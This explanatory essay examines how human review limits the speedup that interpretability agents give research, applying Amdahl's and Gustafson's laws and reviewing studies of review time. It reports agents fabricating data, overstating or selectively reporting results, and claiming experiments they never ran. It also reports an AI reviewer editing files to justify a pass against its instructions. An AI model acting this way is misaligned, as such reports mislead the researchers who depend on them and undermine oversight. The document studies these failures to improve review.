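# Human review as the bottleneck on automated interpretability speedups

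## What interpretability agents produce and what a reviewer checks

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't write the millions or billions of numbers that store what the network learns, and no one can simply read them. For most of the field's history, researchers worked by hand, guessing what some part of the network was for, testing the guess and revising it. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. An interpretability agent plans and runs experiments on a network's internals and reports its conclusions. Each claim in the report is a finding, the work that produces the report is generation, and a researcher's check of the report is human review. Generation has become much faster. If human review has not, the time it takes limits how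 much the research as a whole can speed up.

### The basic terms

Most of these networks are language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a list of numbers for each token, called its activations, through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately.

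A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that corresponds to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour related to the concept. Researchers turned to features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a very large dictionary. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task.

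Three interventions are very common. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a different input and measures how much the output changes. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text (h becomes h + αd, where d is the direction and α the strength) to see whether the output shifts towards the concept the feature is thought to represent.

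### From labels to experiments

In 2023 automated interpretability mostly meant labelling neurons and features. The pipeline that Barez and colleagues treat as the classic one largely follows work by Bills and colleagues that year. A language model reads the texts on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model uses that description to predict how strongly the neuron or feature will fire on new text, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity. Researchers fixed every experiment in this pipeline in advance, but around the turn of 2024 a group at MIT presented agents that chose their own experiments. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) gives the example of an agent that sees a neuron respond to "car" and then tries planes and boats to find out whether the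 neuron responds to road transport or to transport in general. Later agents got whole working environments. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own use of agents, including one that received a genomics model and an open request for interesting features. That agent's results included a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already published.

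By late 2026 a single system can cover the whole process. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chains together four agents that form hypotheses, run experiments with a library of 32 standard methods, verify the results and revise whatever fails. People set the objective and the evaluation criteria, and can step in along the way. However, agents are better at some of the skills involved than others. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on searching a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.91 on telling texts about the concept from lookalikes, compared with 98.92 for features picked by experts. The best agent score on steering was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the expert-picked features. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

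### One finding, from question to report

Pythia-160M is a small, openly available language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the circuits behind this task in the Pythia models and described attention head 6 in layer 2 as a "previous-token head".

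*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains what such heads do in GPT-2 small, another small model. At the token after the first "John", the head attends to the previous token and copies information about "John" into the current position. When "John" appears again, a later head attends to the position holding that copy, which is one way the model can detect the repeat. Still later heads copy a name into the output.

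In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on this circuit and five others. The agent starts with a component, a set of prompts for the task, and measurements already made on ten of those prompts. In each round, it reads the latest results and writes three to five hypotheses that would explain them. For head 2.6, one hypothesis could be that the head attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. Another could be that it attends to names, which sometimes happen to be one position back.

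The agent then runs experiments. It can read attention patterns, patch activations, or project the model's intermediate state onto its vocabulary to see which words score highest, and it can write its own sentences for these tests. In one round on the name task, it proposed a sentence in which Sarah talks to Michael instead of giving him something, to test whether a head's behaviour depended on the verb. Analyses averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls.

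Measurements become a claim at the interpretation step, and for head 2.6 the claim in doubt was the label "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then tested it on 150 examples of general text, and the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. That doesn't quite refute the label, because a head that spread its attention at random over a long passage would pick the previous token far less often, and a head may well do one job in sentences about John and Mary and another elsewhere. But the label would lead readers to expect a figure higher than 42%.

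The agent condenses its findings further in the write-up, into a short description of the head and a summary of the key evidence. A language model then groups heads with similar descriptions and describes each group, so the description a reader finally sees is two steps removed from the measurements.

### What it takes to check a feature, a circuit or a whole model

A feature label is usually the easiest finding to test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) discuss a feature whose automatic label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but left out that the feature responds to informal French. Their agent tests a label by writing twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, then running them all through the model. A script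 can do most of this. Testing is harder when a feature has no single meaning. For another feature, a label about "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research terms did about equally well. A label may also be right about when a feature fires but misleading about how the feature affects the output, and checking that takes a steering experiment.

A reviewer of a circuit explanation checks that the circuit's components perform the task and that each has the role attributed to it. To test whether they perform the task, researchers usually run the model on the normal sentence, replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and see whether the answer is still "Mary". Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Replacing activations in this way doesn't test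 the roles, because a circuit containing head 2.6 gets the same result whatever role the explanation gives that head. Each role needs its own experiments, on enough inputs to show where the behaviour stops, and the circuits that Haklay and colleagues took from the literature had between 8 and 64 attention heads. There is also no settled way to show that a circuit leaves nothing out.

Claims about a whole model's behaviour can take the most work to check. Wang and colleagues report that their system trained a "teacher" model to be careless about laboratory safety, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a "student" on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. A reviewer who wanted to be sure would have to train both models again. They would also want to read the answers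 that passed the filter, because unsafe text among them would explain the result without hidden transmission of traits.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that uncover hidden goals in models. When an agent reports a hidden goal, a reviewer at least knows what to look for. A claim that a model has no hidden goal is much harder to support. Barez and colleagues suggest that researchers limit such claims to what they searched. For example, they could report "no deception circuit" among the top tenth of components and connections by importance score, which leaves open whether there is one in the other nine tenths.

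### The reviewer's questions

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined thirty pieces of interpretability research, twenty by agents and ten by people. Besides a report, they ask for the original plan, the code and data, and a walkthrough of the code. A reviewer who has the plan can notice when an agent has switched, without saying so, from the intended method to one that gave a nicer result.

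A reviewer checks whether the code does what the report describes. One agent, whose task was to explain how a model predicts acronyms, reported a correlation for its circuit, but nothing in the report showed that it had used only the first twenty examples. Reading the code can also show that a criticism of an agent is mistaken. A human judge faulted another agent for switching models without justification, but the code made the switch only after a model had failed to load.

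A reviewer also needs to know whether the result can be reproduced. When an evaluator reran the acronym study on the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The new figure is better, but someone still has to find out why the two differ. Work by human researchers can also be hard to reproduce. One published repository, on erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for its robustness tests, so a reader could not use it to repeat those tests.

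A reviewer also checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An agent that studied the John-and-Mary task wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent proposed a circuit whose removal did less damage than removing random components. Goodfire says its agents tend to be optimistic. They have presented a mediocre accuracy score as "meaningful signal" and invented data when a bug blocked the real results.

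The same question applies to careful papers written by humans. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that a revised label beat the original for roughly 80% of features with two of the three language models they tried. But each original competes against up to four revisions. With four, a revision would come first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good, so the French example is better evidence for their method than the percentage is.

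Last, the reviewer checks whether the finding holds on new inputs or in other models, which depends a good deal on how it is worded. Tigges and colleagues found that the overall procedure for the name task stayed mostly the same over training and across models of very different sizes, even where the individual heads carrying it out changed. So the finding that "the model uses a head that copies from the previous token" may carry over to a larger model, but "head 2.6 does this" applies only to Pythia-160M, and perhaps only to one point in its training.

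A rerun can settle some of this, but a person has to judge much of the rest, such as whether 42% is enough to keep a label. In software development, an agent can use a test suite to check whether its code works. Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent, and names human verification as the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025), one of Bai's co-authors, likewise says the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting agents rather than getting them to run experiments. Both build such agents and base this view on experience, not on a measurement of the whole process. Still, the study of head 2.6 illustrates the imbalance between running experiments and reviewing them. The agent worked through 143 components, three times each. The researchers tested one of those components further on 150 texts and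 still left open whether its published label was right.

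## How review time limits the overall speedup

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives a way to estimate how much human review limits the overall speedup. It is based on an argument that Amdahl (1967) made, without equations, about computers built from many processors. Around 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were housekeeping for managing data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. Amdahl thought designers of specialised machines might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could speed up only the other instructions, so Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

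### Amdahl's law

The formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speedup (the whole job's original time divided by its new time), p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that became faster, and s is how many times faster that part became.

The formula comes from adding up times. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the part that used to take p now takes p/s. If one part starts when the other ends, the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speedup S is the original time divided by this total. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

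In interpretability, generation has become faster, and the rest of the work is human review. If p is the share of the original time spent on generation, the review share is 1 − p. The speedup ceiling is 1/(1 − p), which is the overall speedup if generation took no time.

Suppose a finding used to take 20 hours to generate and 2.2 hours to review. The review time comes from Bai and colleagues, and the 20 hours is invented for illustration. Review is 2.2/22.2, or 9.9%, of the total, so speeding up generation alone can give an overall speedup of at most 22.2/2.2, or 10.1 times.

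| Scenario | Generation (hours) | Review (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | 2.2 | 22.2 | 1 |
| Agents 50 times faster | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Agents 500 times faster | 0.04 | 2.2 | 2.24 | 9.9 |
| Agents 50 times faster, review time halved | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| Agents 50 times faster, review time doubled | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Once agents are 50 times faster, making them another ten times faster saves only 22 minutes per finding, while halving review time saves 66 minutes. Amdahl made the same point about computers, arguing that effort spent on parallel speed is mostly wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

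Review could well take longer for findings made by agents, because the reviewer didn't watch the experiments and can't assume that the agent noticed when something went wrong. If it takes twice as long, the speedup falls to 4.6 and the ceiling to 5.0. Agents would still be worth using, because review would have to take 21.8 hours, almost ten times as long as before, to cancel out the time they save.

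In the table, generation and review happen in turn, but an agent can work on the next finding while a researcher reviews the last one. The pace then depends only on the slower step. A researcher who always has a finding waiting can review one every 2.2 hours, which is 10.1 times the old rate. Agents would need to be only about ten times faster than people to keep that researcher busy. Overlapping the work therefore lets a team reach the ceiling with slower agents, but it doesn't raise the ceiling. If agents produce more than one finding every 2.2 hours, the extra findings join a backlog.

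### The four premises

The ceiling depends on four premises, and each of the main proposals for getting past it rejects one of them.

1. Every finding needs human review. Designed checks attack this premise, because a researcher writes a test once and it then scores many findings.
2. Review time per finding does not fall. Matching the depth of review to the stakes attacks this one, since findings in a low risk tier get a quick look and the average falls.
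3. Reviewers cannot be multiplied. A team that uses AI reviewers can run as many as it can pay for.
4. Only verified findings count as progress. A team that uses unverified findings where little depends on them gets some value from work that nobody has reviewed.

Even a partial failure of any of these premises would change the speedup. If a script could settle half of all findings, average review time would halve, and the speedup with agents 50 times faster would be 14.8.

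The same argument applies to software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that engineers will stop writing code and only review it, and that review will become the bottleneck if they can't keep up with what Claude, its AI model, generates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow because agents produce more code. Hiring doesn't raise the maximum speedup either, because a second researcher doubles the number of findings a team can review but would also have doubled the team's output before there were any agents.

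*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns AI output in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, gives a reason why review time might rise. As AI systems become more accurate, their errors become rarer and human inspectors are more likely to miss them, so finding them can take more work. This problem seems further off for interpretability, where agents still invent data and overstate weak results.

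*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that AI reviewers can't remove people from the process, because a person remains accountable for the result. Someone has to verify the AI's review, and if they delegate that too, a human still has to do the final check. That is true, but the final check may take much less work. If auditing an AI's review took a tenth as long as reviewing the finding, or about 13 minutes, the speedup in the example would be 35.8.

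The fourth premise, that unreviewed findings are worth nothing, is the easiest to overlook. In the 22.2 hours that one finding used to take, agents 50 times faster could generate 55 findings, but a researcher working alongside them could review only ten. Applying Amdahl's law here assumes the other 45 have no value, which underestimates them if some help the researcher decide where to look next.

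### Where generation ends and review begins

The formula uses the share of time spent on review before agents arrived, which is hard to define because people running experiments by hand check their work along the way and don't record that time as review. They rerun an ablation that gave a strange result, look at a few examples, or notice a bug while writing the next function.

Suppose that five of the 20 hours of generation were really checking of this kind. If an agent can take over those checks, the speedup on the original 22.2 hours of work is still 8.5. But if the reviewer doesn't trust the agent's checks and has to redo them, review takes 7.2 hours and the speedup is only 3.0.

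The opposite problem arises when findings used to get no separate review. The review share is then zero, so Amdahl's law puts no limit on the speedup. But if a finding from an agent now needs 2.2 hours of review, agents that work 50 times faster reduce the total time from 20 hours to 2.6 (0.4 hours of work plus the new review step), a speedup of 7.7.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that people can rarely obtain the sequential share of a computer program in practice and should work with measured times instead. For interpretability, that would mean recording how many hours of researchers' time a finding takes with and without agents, from the first question to the point where the team will rely on it. Researchers then don't have to sort every hour into generation or review. The two findings must still be comparable, just as Amdahl's Law applies, according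 to Shi, only when both versions of a program carry out the same total number of steps.

### When the work grows

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a more powerful computer to run the same problem faster, and instead run a larger problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues had run three scientific programs on 1,024 processors and achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Sequential work took up 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time, and Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only about 200 even at 0.4%. Gustafson explained that sequential work, such as loading the program, hardly grows with the size of the problem.

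Gustafson's law is S = (1 − q) + q × s, where q is the share of the *new* total time spent on the part that was sped up. Shi later showed that it is mathematically equivalent to Amdahl's law. The two laws had seemed to conflict because Gustafson measured his percentages on the parallel machine. As a share of single-processor time, the sequential work was less than 0.001%, and with that figure Amdahl's law gives almost exactly the speedups Gustafson reported. In the interpretability example, generation takes 0.4 of the new 2.6 hours, so q is 15.4%, and Gustafson's law also gives a speedup of 8.5.

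The objection still matters because it affects how a team might use its agents. An agent could spend 20 hours on a finding instead of 24 minutes, and do work that would take a person 1,000 hours. If review still took 2.2 hours, the speedup would be 1,002.2/22.2, or 45.1. But if the agent used those 20 hours to produce fifty separate findings that each needed 2.2 hours of review, the speedup would again be 8.5.

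So the gain depends on whether review time grows with the amount of work. Testing an attention head on 150,000 sentences instead of 150 changes one number in the report and hardly gives a reviewer more to read, but explaining more heads or adding new kinds of experiment adds material to review.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort generally does grow in proportion to the task. In Liang's model, a task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, which means that the agent can't predict what the person wants and the person has to specify it. The person also spends time verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces, at average costs of c_v, c_c and c_d per decision. Total human effort is:

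H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Better agents make the sum in brackets smaller, but unless it reaches zero, a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. In Liang's simulations, a more accurate agent that caught 80% of its own errors and needed less checking cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to task size. These simulations only put numbers into the model, and Liang acknowledges that the proportionality comes from the assumptions.

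The model makes five assumptions. Decisions are roughly independent and take about the same effort each. Every decision is either novel or routine, and the fraction that is novel stays constant. Verification takes longer when there is more output. The person knows from the start what they want. The agent doesn't learn during the task.

Liang thinks the last of these is the most likely to fail. If an agent learned quickly enough from what the person told it, the effort of specifying a task would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. As of March 2026, Liang knew of no system that did this. A modest version seems plausible in interpretability, though. Once a reviewer has decided whether 42% is enough to call something a previous-token head, an agent can apply the same threshold to every other head it examines just by keeping the decision in its context.

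The assumption that verification effort grows in proportion to a finding's size already fails for some findings. A script can score feature labels on new texts, and Liang accepts that automated tests could reduce verification to a fixed amount of effort. The assumption looks more realistic for circuits, because one with 64 heads has eight times as many roles to check as one with 8, unless many of the heads do the same thing.

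Liang also argues from reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, so a person has to check its work at intervals. For each stretch between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being free of mistakes, the person has to check every 22 steps. Liang describes the benefit of better agents as merely logarithmic, but by the same formula an agent that is right 99.9% of the time needs a check only every 223 steps. Human effort per step falls about tenfold, although total effort still grows in proportion to the length of the task.

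### When cheap work replaces slow work

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of work, with 2.2 hours of review for every 20 hours' worth of generation. When one kind of work takes much less time, people usually do more of it and less of the other. For example, a researcher might have an agent repeat an experiment in five different ways and then skip reading the code line by line. If the extra experiments partly replace review, the formula understates the gain.

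Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, uses a more general formula from economics. With the same symbols as before, it is:

S = ((1 − p) + p × s^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When ε is 0, neither can replace the other, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As ε approaches 1, the speedup approaches s^p. As ε grows very large, the speedup approaches s, as if the slow work didn't matter.

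In the 20-hour example with agents 50 times faster, the formula gives the speedups below. The review times come from the same model, assuming researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

| Elasticity of substitution | Overall speedup | Review time per finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 19 minutes |
| 1 | 33.9 | under 3 minutes |

The larger speedups depend on spending much less review time per finding. A speedup of 33.9 means that fifty findings, reviewed in the time that one finding used to get, are worth as much as 33.9 fully reviewed findings. This is hard to believe for circuit explanations, but easier to believe for feature labels that a script has already tested.

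METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates three quantities that people often confuse. "Uplift on old tasks" is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. "Uplift on new tasks" is how much longer the work they do now would take without it. "Uplift in value" is how much more they achieve. In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, each of which takes an hour, and AI halves the time a code change takes. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer keeps the same schedule and makes eight code changes instead of four, that day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is between the two.

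Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that, under certain conditions, the uplift in value always lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. The chief conditions are that people divide their time as well as possible and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 8.5 on old tasks when agents are 50 times faster. Gustafson's argument gives an uplift of 45.1 on new tasks if the team keeps its old division of time and lets agents do 50 times as much generation. Under these conditions, the team's uplift in value is therefore at least 8.5, and the speedup ceiling limits only a team that keeps reviewing each finding as before.

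The true gain is probably nearer the low end, partly because agents do some of what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. At ten minutes each, labelling a dictionary of 131,072 features by hand would take about eleven working years. An agent that does it overnight has not produced eleven years' worth of progress, because nobody would have spent eleven years on it. The figure for s can overstate the gain for the same reason. Agents may be 50 times faster at the experiments they run now, but not at the ones researchers used to run.

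Estimates of a speedup can vary greatly depending on how it is defined. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much on projects they would have worked on anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead estimates how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything, to be as productive without AI, and its rough guess is 1.55 times.

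Another reply to the substitution argument is that some review has no substitute. If a company requires a researcher to check a claim about a model's hidden goals before acting on it, more experiments by the same agent can't replace that check. For such a claim, ε is close to zero and Amdahl's law applies almost as written.

The best evidence against a fixed mix comes from software. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this would have been impossible if code and other work had to stay in proportion. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled their output of code. Kwa concludes that ε is probably at least 0.5 and that coding agents alone have made the researchers about 2.5 times as productive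 overall.

Others at METR disagree. Kwa quotes one of them, Nate Rush, who argues that if AI writes code that is 1.5 times as wordy, and roughly half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails. A fixed mix would allow an increase of 2.5 times if coding had originally taken up 60% of researchers' time instead of 50%. So the evidence for substitution depends heavily on how much of the new code is useful. Substitution is probably harder in interpretability, where researchers often can't rely on test suites as engineers do.

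## What human review costs and what it misses

The 2.2-hour review time in the examples above comes from Bai and colleagues, who seem to be the only researchers to have timed people checking interpretability work. They also had an AI reviewer check the same projects against the same checklist, which gives some idea of what the people missed.

### The study and its timings

In ten of the thirty projects, an agent tried to replicate a published result, such as the circuit behind the John-and-Mary task. Its prompt stated the hypothesis and suggested methods. In another ten, an agent investigated a question with no known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

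Every item on the checklist was pass or fail. Some covered coherence, meaning whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together, and one of these required error bars or significance tests. Others covered reproducibility and required a fresh attempt, working from the plan and code, to match the original numbers to within 5%. A few covered generalisability, such as whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model.

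Three of the paper's authors did the human reviews, one person per project, and reran the code as part of the review. The AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent, is a set of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code. It reviewed each project three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three reviews.

| Projects | Average human review | Typical AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Replications by agents | 1.0 hour | under 30 minutes |
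| Open questions studied by agents | 2.3 hours | under 30 minutes |
| Human-written repositories | 3.35 hours | about an hour |

The average review time of 2.2 hours covers all three groups, but it is about right for agents' projects on open questions, which are what a team mostly wants agents for. Those projects took 2.3 hours to review. The average for all the agents' projects is only 1.65 hours, which would raise the speedup ceiling in the 20-hour example from 10.1 to 13.1, because half of them were replications with a well-defined set-up and a published answer. Human-written repositories took longer to review, but they held more code and the reviewers had to work out the plan from the paper, so the longer times don't mean that people's work is harder to check like for like.

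### What was wrong with the projects

The AI reviewer flagged at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%. These figures make the problems sound more serious than they were. Many of the reproducibility failures were code blocks that crashed because of a missing package or mismatched array shapes, and agents often fixed these crashes in the next block.

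The item on error bars and significance tests accounts for the whole coherence figure. All twenty of the agents' projects and four of the ten human-written ones failed it, which is 24 of 30, or 80%. The published averages also imply that only one project failed the item on whether the conclusions match the recorded results. Overall, the human-written projects did only slightly better than the agents' projects, passing 78.9% of items compared with about 75%.

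Only one project's conclusions contradicted its results. In that project, the John-and-Mary replication, an agent claimed strong support from a circuit that scored −4.2%. The agent chose attention heads using thresholds it never justified. It then tested whether those heads could do the task alone by measuring how strongly they favoured the right name over the wrong one and dividing by the same measurement for the full model. A circuit that matched the full model would score 100% and one with no preference between the names would score zero, so the negative score means this circuit slightly favoured the wrong name on average.

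The agent carried out all five steps of its plan, so a reviewer who checked only that would have passed the project. The human reviewer failed it but wrote only that the justification was insufficient, while the AI reviewer identified the contradiction. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it had learned in training about the published circuit, a risk in any replication of well-known work.

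The error in the study of acronyms, where the agent had used only the first twenty examples, took much more work to find. One part of MechEvalAgent rebuilt the experiment from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so it couldn't copy the conclusion. It found a largely overlapping circuit, but the correlation differed from the reported one by more than 5% in all three runs. The item failed, and a search of the code found the cause in a single line. The human reviewer had found nothing wrong. Someone reading the code could easily miss a detail that small, and nothing in the report pointed to it.

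People also caught errors that the AI reviewer missed. In a project on how models handle instructions in several languages, an agent gave a neuron a support value of +0.13, supposedly an average over the full task. A human reviewer noticed that the number came from translation alone. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on numbers in agent-written research, calls this misattribution, where an agent produced a number but reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Rerunning the code may not expose such an error because the number comes out the same, so the reviewer has to check what it measures.

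### How much each reviewer found

The human reviewers found 87 issues. The AI reviewer found 67 of these and 51 others, which brings the number of known issues to 138. The human reviewers found 63% of the known issues and the AI reviewer found 86%.

Neither percentage is a true detection rate, because nobody knows how many issues there were. Ecologists use the capture-recapture method to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same method can be applied here. If the two reviewers' chances of finding an issue were independent, there would be about 87 × 118 / 67, or 153, issues in total, including about 15 that neither reviewer found. The real total could be higher, since an issue that is easy for one reviewer to find is probably easy for the other.

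It could also be lower, because some of the 138 may not be real problems, and no independent judge decided which were. On the item about redundant code, people and the AI reviewer agreed only 30% to 40% of the time, mainly because the AI reviewer objected when an agent copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, and people did not. When Bai and colleagues asked the human reviewers to rate the AI's judgements, the ratings averaged above 4.7 out of 5, but these reviewers had co-written the paper and helped to create the system they were rating.

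The comparison also favours the AI reviewer because it had three attempts at each project, while each person had one. A failure in any of the three counted. When Bai and colleagues counted only failures that appeared in at least two runs, agreement with people rose to 89.4%.

The researchers' main result, agreement above 80% between the AI reviewer and people, is weaker than it looks. About three quarters of items passed, and people failed fewer items than the AI reviewer did, so a program that passed everything would also have agreed with people roughly 80% of the time. The 67 shared issues are better evidence that the AI reviewer found real problems. But in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

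Reviewers mostly missed problems with reproducibility and generalisability, which have to be checked by running code. Bai and colleagues attribute this to limited time. Yet their reviewers had more to work with than most, including a checklist, the original plan, all the code and an average of over two hours. A colleague who reads a report between meetings will probably find fewer problems.

### Errors that a report hides

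In its October 2025 account of using research agents, Goodfire describes three recurring errors: taking shortcuts, reporting results selectively, and mistaking bugs for breakthroughs. A report can contain any of these errors and still read well.

The shortcuts include invented data. Goodfire gives a typical justification, in which the agent couldn't download a dataset and so would draw the trend it expected to see. The resulting figure is hard to fault because the reader expects the same trend. A reviewer has to trace the plotted numbers back to a file, then find out whether a model produced that file. Checks can be fake too. Tan describes an agent whose "validation" of a John-and-Mary circuit only looked up whether each component was on the list it had been given. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier account of their system, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) report that agents claimed to have run ablations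 that were nowhere in the code.

Agents from more than one company invent data. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the only correct response is to admit failure. When the data were missing, all seven models tested made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it.

Selective reporting is even harder to see, because every sentence in the report may be true. Goodfire gives the example of a write-up that emphasises the one input in a hundred that showed a positive result, and a reader can't notice the other 99 if the write-up omits them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether a language model could detect particular flaws in projects from two automated research systems, where half the projects had the flaw and half didn't. For projects that had reported whichever result looked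 best on the test data, the model caught 32% from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. The false alarm rate was about a quarter in both cases.

Across the four flaws they studied, the model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when given everything. A person might do better than this model, a fairly small one from 2025, but people can't see runs that the paper leaves out either. In a similar comparison by Bai and colleagues, MechEvalAgent's agreement with people fell to about 45% without the code or the ability to run it. That result is harder to interpret, because the restricted versions tended to give a failing grade to whatever they couldn't check.

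An agent that mistakes a bug for a breakthrough may report what it believes, leaving reviewers no sign of concealment to find. Goodfire gives the example of an agent that accepts 100% accuracy at face value. An experienced researcher would be suspicious of a perfect score, but a bug that raised accuracy from 71% to 78% would look like ordinary progress.

Reviewers may mistake an implausibly high score for an excellent result if they don't know what score is achievable. Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no sound method could score much above 80% or 70%. One of the systems reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its twenty runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller or synthetic set, and its papers did not always mention this.

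Newer agents seem to do less of this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on model use. They read the agents' raw model calls and all the code, and found no attempt to misrepresent results. Subagents made up or misreported something five times, but the agent in charge had instructions to double-check and caught it each time.

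The original papers' authors still rejected both of the agents' papers. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Rerunning the experiments wouldn't expose this error. It can be seen in the report, but only by someone who knows the subject well enough to see how many other signals the agent could have tried. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading at this depth takes an expert days, which is why they covered only two papers. So review may not get much quicker if agents become more honest, because the remaining errors would be ones of judgement.

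### Feature labels

A single feature label is a far smaller finding than the result of any of these projects. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in work for a mentoring programme in autumn 2025, checked fifty labels by hand. The labels came from Delphi, a widely used version of the classic labelling pipeline, and described features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature, the researchers wrote their own explanation for comparison, then judged Delphi's on criteria such as whether it covered most of the feature's activity and was short enough to read.

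Nineteen of the fifty labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the texts that activate a feature when its real role was to promote certain words in the output. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words where the researchers used 14. Only two were factually wrong, so most of the failed labels needed work but were not false.

They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses and steer the model, and compared it with Delphi and human experts on 27 features. A language model scored each explanation, mostly by using it to predict where the feature fires. Delphi averaged 83.8%, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%. (The 58% given for the experts in the study's summary is their score on only one of the three tests.) The experts had the best explanation for only one feature.

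Experts' lower scores don't show that people are worse at explaining features. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on predicting which sentences activate the feature, while Delphi's label, which mentions only "so far", scored 97.5%. The experts had looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, and the details they added seem to have made the scoring model's predictions less accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne think many features may have no neat one-sentence explanation, and call their results weak evidence for this. But the scoring method could equally be the cause, and their own examples suggest that it is.

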